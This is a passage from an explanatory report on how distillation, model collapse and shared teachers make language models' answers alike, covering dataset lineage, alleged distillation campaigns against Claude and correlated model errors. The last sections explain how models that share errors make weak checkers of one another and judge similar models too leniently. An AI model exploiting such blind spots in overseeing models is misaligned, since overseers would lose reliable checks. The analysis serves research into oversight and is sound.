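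$$|C_T - C_S| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)}.$$

The teacher that recommends staying 80% of the time has a $C_T$ of 0.68, or about 1.5 effective answers. If the divergence is 0.01, the student's chance of giving the same answer twice must lie between 0.58 and 0.78, or 1.3 to 1.7 effective answers. The theorem holds for any source of training answers, so a student that closely matches a narrow teacher will be narrow too. For long answers the limit often rules nothing out, because the divergence adds up over hundreds of tokens and a limit of 1 or more allows any value.

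SFT therefore moves the student towards the range of answers in its training data, much as it does with the teacher's other traits. DPO and the selection of top answers can make the student's range narrower than the teacher's. If they raise the 80% lean to 95%, the effective number of answers falls from about 1.5 to 1.1.

### Repeated training on model output

Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality and variety when each model in a series trains on the output of the one before. Sampling alone can cause this loss, without any reward or judge. Rare expressions disappear first. If a model uses a phrase once in a thousand answers, a set of 2,000 answers has a 14% chance of not containing it, in which case the next model has no example to learn from. Small errors also build up with each round.

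Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, ran such a series with GPT-2. The first model trained on 2,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each later generation was a fresh copy of GPT-2 that trained on 2,000 passages, some or all written by the previous generation. Wang measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting human text it has not seen. In a control series trained only on human text, perplexity stayed at about 33.5.

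| Share of model-written text | Added perplexity after one generation | After seven generations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 15.5 | 93.5 |

With no human text, Distinct-2 fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Keeping even a quarter of the text human prevented most of the damage.

To test whether several sources help, Wang also had five models write the synthetic passages instead of one. After seven generations without human text, this reduced the added perplexity only from about 88 to 86, and with half human text it made no detectable difference. All five models were versions of GPT-2, so they probably had similar tendencies. The result is therefore weak evidence about mixing answers from teachers as different as R1 and GPT-4.

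Distillation usually takes one step. A student learns from a stronger teacher, and the next student typically starts from a new base model and a new teacher, so errors have less chance to build up. In Wang's all-synthetic series, the first step caused only about a sixth of the final damage. The 62% loss in Olmo 3 is also a different kind of change from collapse, since the model became much better at its tasks while its range shrank.

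Some developers distill in chains, training models on the output of models that were themselves distilled. These chains resemble Wang's series more closely, but they usually add new prompts, human text or rewards for correct answers. Wang's figures suggest that the amount of human text matters a great deal, though nobody has shown that they hold for models thousands of times larger than GPT-2.

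## Whether shared teachers make different models alike

Between-model homogeneity is similarity among different models' answers to the same prompt. It can occur even when each model gives a wide range of answers, because the models may all have the same range. Many developers use the same few teachers, so distillation is an obvious possible cause, but their models have other things in common too.

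### Varied models that agree

Suppose model A recommends staying near the ageing parents in 90% of its answers and taking the job in 10%, while model B does the reverse. The chance that one answer from each model gives the same advice is

$$M_{AB} = \sum_a p_a q_a,$$

where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the shares of A's and B's answers that are of kind $a$. Here the chance is 0.18. Both models then learn from a teacher that gives each recommendation half the time, and both end up doing the same. Each model has become more varied, going from about 1.2 effective answers to 2, but their answers now match half the time. A user who asks both models used to hear two different recommendations in 82% of cases and now does so in 50%.

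Raw likeness between models also depends on how repetitive each one is. If $M_{AA}$ is the chance that two of A's answers match, $M_{AB}$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{M_{AA} M_{BB}}$. Dividing by this limit gives a score that is 0 when two models have no answers in common and 1 when they give the same answers in the same proportions. In the example, this raises the score from 0.22 to 1. The same division works, to a close approximation, for average embedding similarity.

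The argument that distillation makes models from different developers more alike depends on three claims: a few teachers supply much of the training data, students inherit those teachers' preferences, and the inherited preferences replace differences the students would otherwise have had.

### How concentrated the teachers are

Nobody has counted what share of the world's training data each teacher wrote. The nearest substitute is a map of which open datasets were built from which others. To make it, a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had language models read the documentation of popular datasets and list their sources, and people checked the doubtful cases. *OpenDataArena* (2025) traced 70 leading datasets back to a network of 411, joined by 941 links. MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, was a source for 16 other datasets, and GSM8K was a source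 for 13. The paper describes the result as "strong systemic homogenization".

*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the team's next paper, started from 83 datasets and reached 430, with 971 links between them. It also checked for exact duplicates and found that more than 1% of the examples were redundant in 17 of the 83 datasets. The worst case was open-instruct-v1, at 46%, because its makers had included one dataset along with a larger one that already contained it.

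These maps count datasets, not teachers. People wrote the questions in MATH and GSM8K, and two developers can reuse them with answers from different models. Reuse was also lighter in general conversation, where a teacher's tone and values can show most. In *Tracing the Roots*, the most reused general dataset was a source for 7 others, while MATH was a source for 19. Some of the measurements are also unstable. General datasets were an average of 4.83 steps from their origins in the earlier paper and 1.05 in the later one, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers select and classify datasets.

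However, the duplicate check can miss a shared teacher because it counts only examples with the same instruction, input and output. Two datasets containing one model's answers to different questions would show no overlap.

Many datasets name their teacher in their documentation, and the same names recur. DeepSeek-R1 generated the solutions in OpenR1-Math-220k and the reasoning in codeforces-cots, both of which appear on the team's maps. QwQ-32B generated the answers in OpenThoughts3, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B together taught Olmo 3 Think. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback. So the claim that a few teachers dominate is plausible for open models, at least for reasoning data, though it still lacks a proper count.

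### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Companies with closed training data rarely name their teacher models, so most of the evidence about which teachers they used comes from firms that say rivals copied their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

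| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, rewording politically sensitive queries |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also wrote that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms, which suggests that some of these labs used several American models as teachers.

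The reported numbers grew over the year. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. In September, a Tom's Hardware headline, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, put Alibaba's total at 151 million training queries. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven China-based labs.

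OpenAI made similar accusations in a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", and that accounts linked to them had bypassed its access restrictions. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) adds that OpenAI also pointed to other Chinese model providers and university labs in the memo.

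TechRadar reported in July that Moonshot AI has denied distilling. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and TechInformed found that none of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had publicly responded when it published. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times either. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". An open letter defending open-weight models also supported distillation, which surprised the programmer Simon Willison.

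Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Even if the figures are accurate, they count exchanges, not the share of a student's training data that came from Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure how widespread the practice is in China's AI industry. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million examples during SFT. Thirteen million exchanges could supply a large part of a training set that size, though one coding task can take dozens of exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would supply a small part.

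The kind of data matters as much as the amount. Most of the prompts in the February cases concerned coding and tools, which give a teacher few chances to offer advice or opinions. But Anthropic's September report describes labs that buy transcripts of other people's conversations with American models, or secretly reroute their own users' requests to Claude. These conversations can cover any subject, so they would carry more of Claude's tone and judgement.

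A developer can also use a teacher to give a student preferences the teacher does not have. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" versions of sensitive queries to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. A student trained on this data would learn to follow DeepSeek's policy in wording similar to Claude's.

### What a shared teacher replaces

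Experiments leave little doubt that students pick up a teacher's style. Lee and colleagues found a further sign of this when they measured how many pairs of neighbouring words each model's answers shared with GPT-4o's. Phi-4, which Microsoft trained on a lot of GPT output, scored 0.277, slightly higher than another version of GPT-4o (0.269). Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.213 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.189. It is less certain that students pick up a teacher's values, because transfer ratios varied widely between experiments.

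Inheriting a teacher's preferences makes two student models more alike only if it overwrites a difference between them. The best evidence that this can happen is Sun and colleagues' experiment, in which two different base models became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Christian and colleagues' reward models are evidence against it, since training on identical preference data did not remove the difference in values between the Llama and Gemma models.

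The two results are compatible. Sun and colleagues' students copied whole texts, and the study measured how recognisable their writing was. Christian and colleagues' models learned only which of two answers was better, and the study measured which values they favoured. A shared teacher may therefore remove most of the difference in how two models write while leaving some of the difference in what they favour. Nobody has measured both in the same students.

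### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence that released models resemble one another comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They give detailed results for 25 of the models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several from Alibaba's Qwen family. They measured how similar answers were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

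When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.82 to those of one Qwen model and 0.81 to those of GPT-4o.

The within-model results are reported in bands, and using the midpoints gives an overall average of about 0.86. The between-model figures are roughly 0.83 to 0.95 times that average. By this measure, asking a second model adds only a little more variety than asking the first one again.

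Different models also give similar individual answers. Asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models produced 1,250 answers that formed two main clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would come from one model if every model had its own way of answering. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a set of phone cases with the words "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, but because they share a developer, that match is little evidence of similarity across developers.

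Answers score as highly similar partly because they respond to the same request. Any two descriptions of a phone case mention phones, cases and design, even if their ideas are very different. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this only gives a sense of the scale. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between answers that 25 people wrote to the same request.

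The study also tested how well models judge open-ended answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings, of which 18,750 scored single answers and 12,500 compared two answers. Twenty-five people rated each item, and they often disagreed. Reward models and model judges tracked the average human rating less closely when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them.

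Some of that drop is statistical, since any score correlates less well with quality when the answers barely differ in quality. The drop still matters for training because, if people rate two answers as equally good but a reward model consistently scores one higher, training will push every model that uses this reward towards that answer.

Jiang and colleagues do not establish why the models are alike. They mention shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data as possible causes, and note that GPT and Qwen models resembled even models outside their own families. This could happen if many of the other models had been trained on GPT's output, but also if GPT and Qwen write the most typical answers, because a model near the middle of a group is close to all the others.

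### Shared mistakes

Models that use similar metaphors might only have similar stylistic preferences. Similar mistakes are stronger evidence of a common source, because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. Two accurate models must often agree because they are both right, but when both are wrong they can easily give different answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models also shared many errors even when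 they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if each kept its accuracy but made its mistakes independently. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of single answers. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes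 become more similar as models become more capable.

Shared teachers could explain this trend, since a student that learns a teacher's wrong answers will repeat them. The tests could also explain it, because some wrong options are far more tempting than others and some answer keys contain errors. As models improve, a growing share of their answers marked wrong may be on questions where the key is wrong, and two good models will agree on those questions because both are right.

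### Causes other than teachers

Overlapping pretraining text can make models alike before any distillation. Every large developer trains on much of the same public web, which includes the centuries-old comparison of time to a river. But the base models that Fortier and colleagues tested did not all favour the same image, so the overlap in web text was not enough by itself to make them agree. The released models in *Artificial Hivemind* mostly wrote about rivers. This suggests that something later in training matters too, but the evidence is weak because the prompts and the models were different.

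Similar rewards can make models alike even without a teacher. Suppose one developer's model uses the river in 30% of its metaphors and another's in 70%. Each developer hires its own raters, but both groups slightly prefer the river and give it a reward higher by 1. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the formula for an ideally tuned model multiplies the odds of the river by about 55 in both cases. The models end at 96% and 99%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to about 3. In practice, developers also share preference datasets, public leaderboards and judge models, which makes their rewards more alike than independent raters would.

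Some questions have one answer that comes naturally. People asked for a number between one and ten often say seven, and people asked for a metaphor about time would probably often mention rivers. Agreement between models on such questions needs no special explanation unless the models agree more than people do.

All of these causes probably contribute, and they can reinforce one another. A teacher's preference for an image may come from the web, grow stronger through reward training, and then spread through distillation to models whose developers never rewarded it. Shared teachers would then add to the convergence without having started it. The released models that Jiang and colleagues compared differ in too many ways for anyone to tell how much each cause contributes.

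### Whether several teachers help

A simple example shows how much a shared teacher could matter. Suppose two students, if trained only on their own data, would recommend staying near the parents in 30% and 70% of their answers. Suppose also that the transfer ratio is 0.5, so each student ends up halfway between its own rate and its teacher's.

| Who teaches the students | Student A | Student B | Gap |
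|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Both learn from a teacher at 80% | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Both learn from an equal mix of teachers at 20% and 80% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| A learns from the teacher at 20%, B from the one at 80% | 25% | 75% | 50 points |

Sharing a mix of two teachers halves the gap between the students, just as sharing one teacher does. The second teacher changes where both students end up and may well make each one more varied. The students stay different only if their developers choose different teachers or different mixes, and even then the gap can shrink. If A had learned from the teacher at 80% and B from the one at 20%, the gap would have shrunk to 10 points, with A now recommending staying more often than B.

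The size of the effect also depends heavily on the transfer ratio. At a ratio of 0.05, which is within the survey experiment's range, a shared teacher would narrow the gap only from 40 points to 38.

Using separate teachers does little to make students differ if the teachers already agree. With teachers at 75% and 80%, giving each student its own would widen the gap by at most 2.5 points compared with sharing one. Several obvious candidates seem to agree, since GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen models gave similar answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. Some may even have taught one another. In preliminary results, Rawat and colleagues ranked R1 as the most likely teacher of QwQ-32B. If that is right, the two teachers of Olmo 3 Think were less independent than they appear.

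A developer who wants a distinctive model should compare how candidate teachers answer the prompts that matter before adding them, because the number of teachers is a poor guide to how distinctive the model will be.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could isolate the effect of shared teachers by training four groups of eight students, all copies of one base model. Every student would get the same prompts and the same number of answers, but each would get its own random sample of answers so that no two train on identical text. The first group would learn from a single teacher, and the second from the same mix of eight teachers. In the third group, each student would have a different teacher. The fourth group would learn from answers written by people, with different writers for each student.

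The researchers would then compare the students within each group, using the score that adjusts for each model's repetitiveness. If the simple model is right, students of the shared mix should be about as alike as students of the single teacher, and students with separate teachers should differ more. Copies of one base model have few differences for training to remove, so the experiment would need a second round with eight different base models.

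The comparison has to be between students of equal quality, because making fewer mistakes is enough to make a group look more alike. Researchers could compare the students at points in training where their scores match, and include only answers that people rate as equally good. The prompts should cover advice and contested questions as well as metaphors, because style and values may converge at different rates.

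No published study appears to include all of these groups, but some include part of the design. Sun and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT dialogues used different base models and one teacher. Their other experiment used one base model and two teachers, whose students were easy to tell apart. Together, these results suggest that the teacher affects how a student's text looks more than the base model does. Cui and Pei found that 20 students of one GPT-2 teacher were nearly indistinguishable, but their study had no students of other teachers for comparison.

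*OpenDataArena* comes closest in scale, with over 600 training runs of three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B) on more than 120 datasets with fixed settings. It compares the resulting models only by benchmark scores. Anyone with access to the models could group the datasets by teacher, give every model the same open-ended prompts, and test whether students of the same teacher resemble one another more than students of different teachers do. The datasets also differ in their prompts and subjects, so this would be an easy first test but could not replace the controlled experiment.

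### Who is affected when models agree

People who write with a chatbot's help are the largest group affected. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories to be more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. All the ideas came from one model. If different models tended to produce different ideas, variety would return as people spread across several chatbots. Similarity between models removes that safeguard, and individual writers can't notice the loss because each sees only one good story.

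Suppose five employers each use a model to screen résumés, and each model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people. All five will reject about 3 in 10,000 qualified applicants if the models make their mistakes independently, and 2,000 in 10,000 if they always make the same mistakes. Real systems fall between these extremes, and the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured move them towards the higher figure.

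Agreement also weakens systems in which one model checks another. If five judges are each wrong on 20% of answers and err independently, their majority will be wrong only 5.8% of the time, but if they always err together, the panel will be no better than one judge. The medical study cited in *AI Consilium* suggests that real panels can gain little over a single judge. Goel and colleagues found that judges also give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A teacher that judges its own student is therefore likely to be too lenient on the mistakes the student inherited from it.

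Models should agree on questions with a clearly right answer, such as the maximum safe dose of a medicine. A developer who uses one model to check another needs to know how often the checker misses the other model's errors, which the checker's average accuracy doesn't measure. The developer can find out by planting known errors of the kind the checked model tends to make and counting how many the checker misses. This test works whether the two models share a teacher, a pretraining set or only a preference for the same answers.
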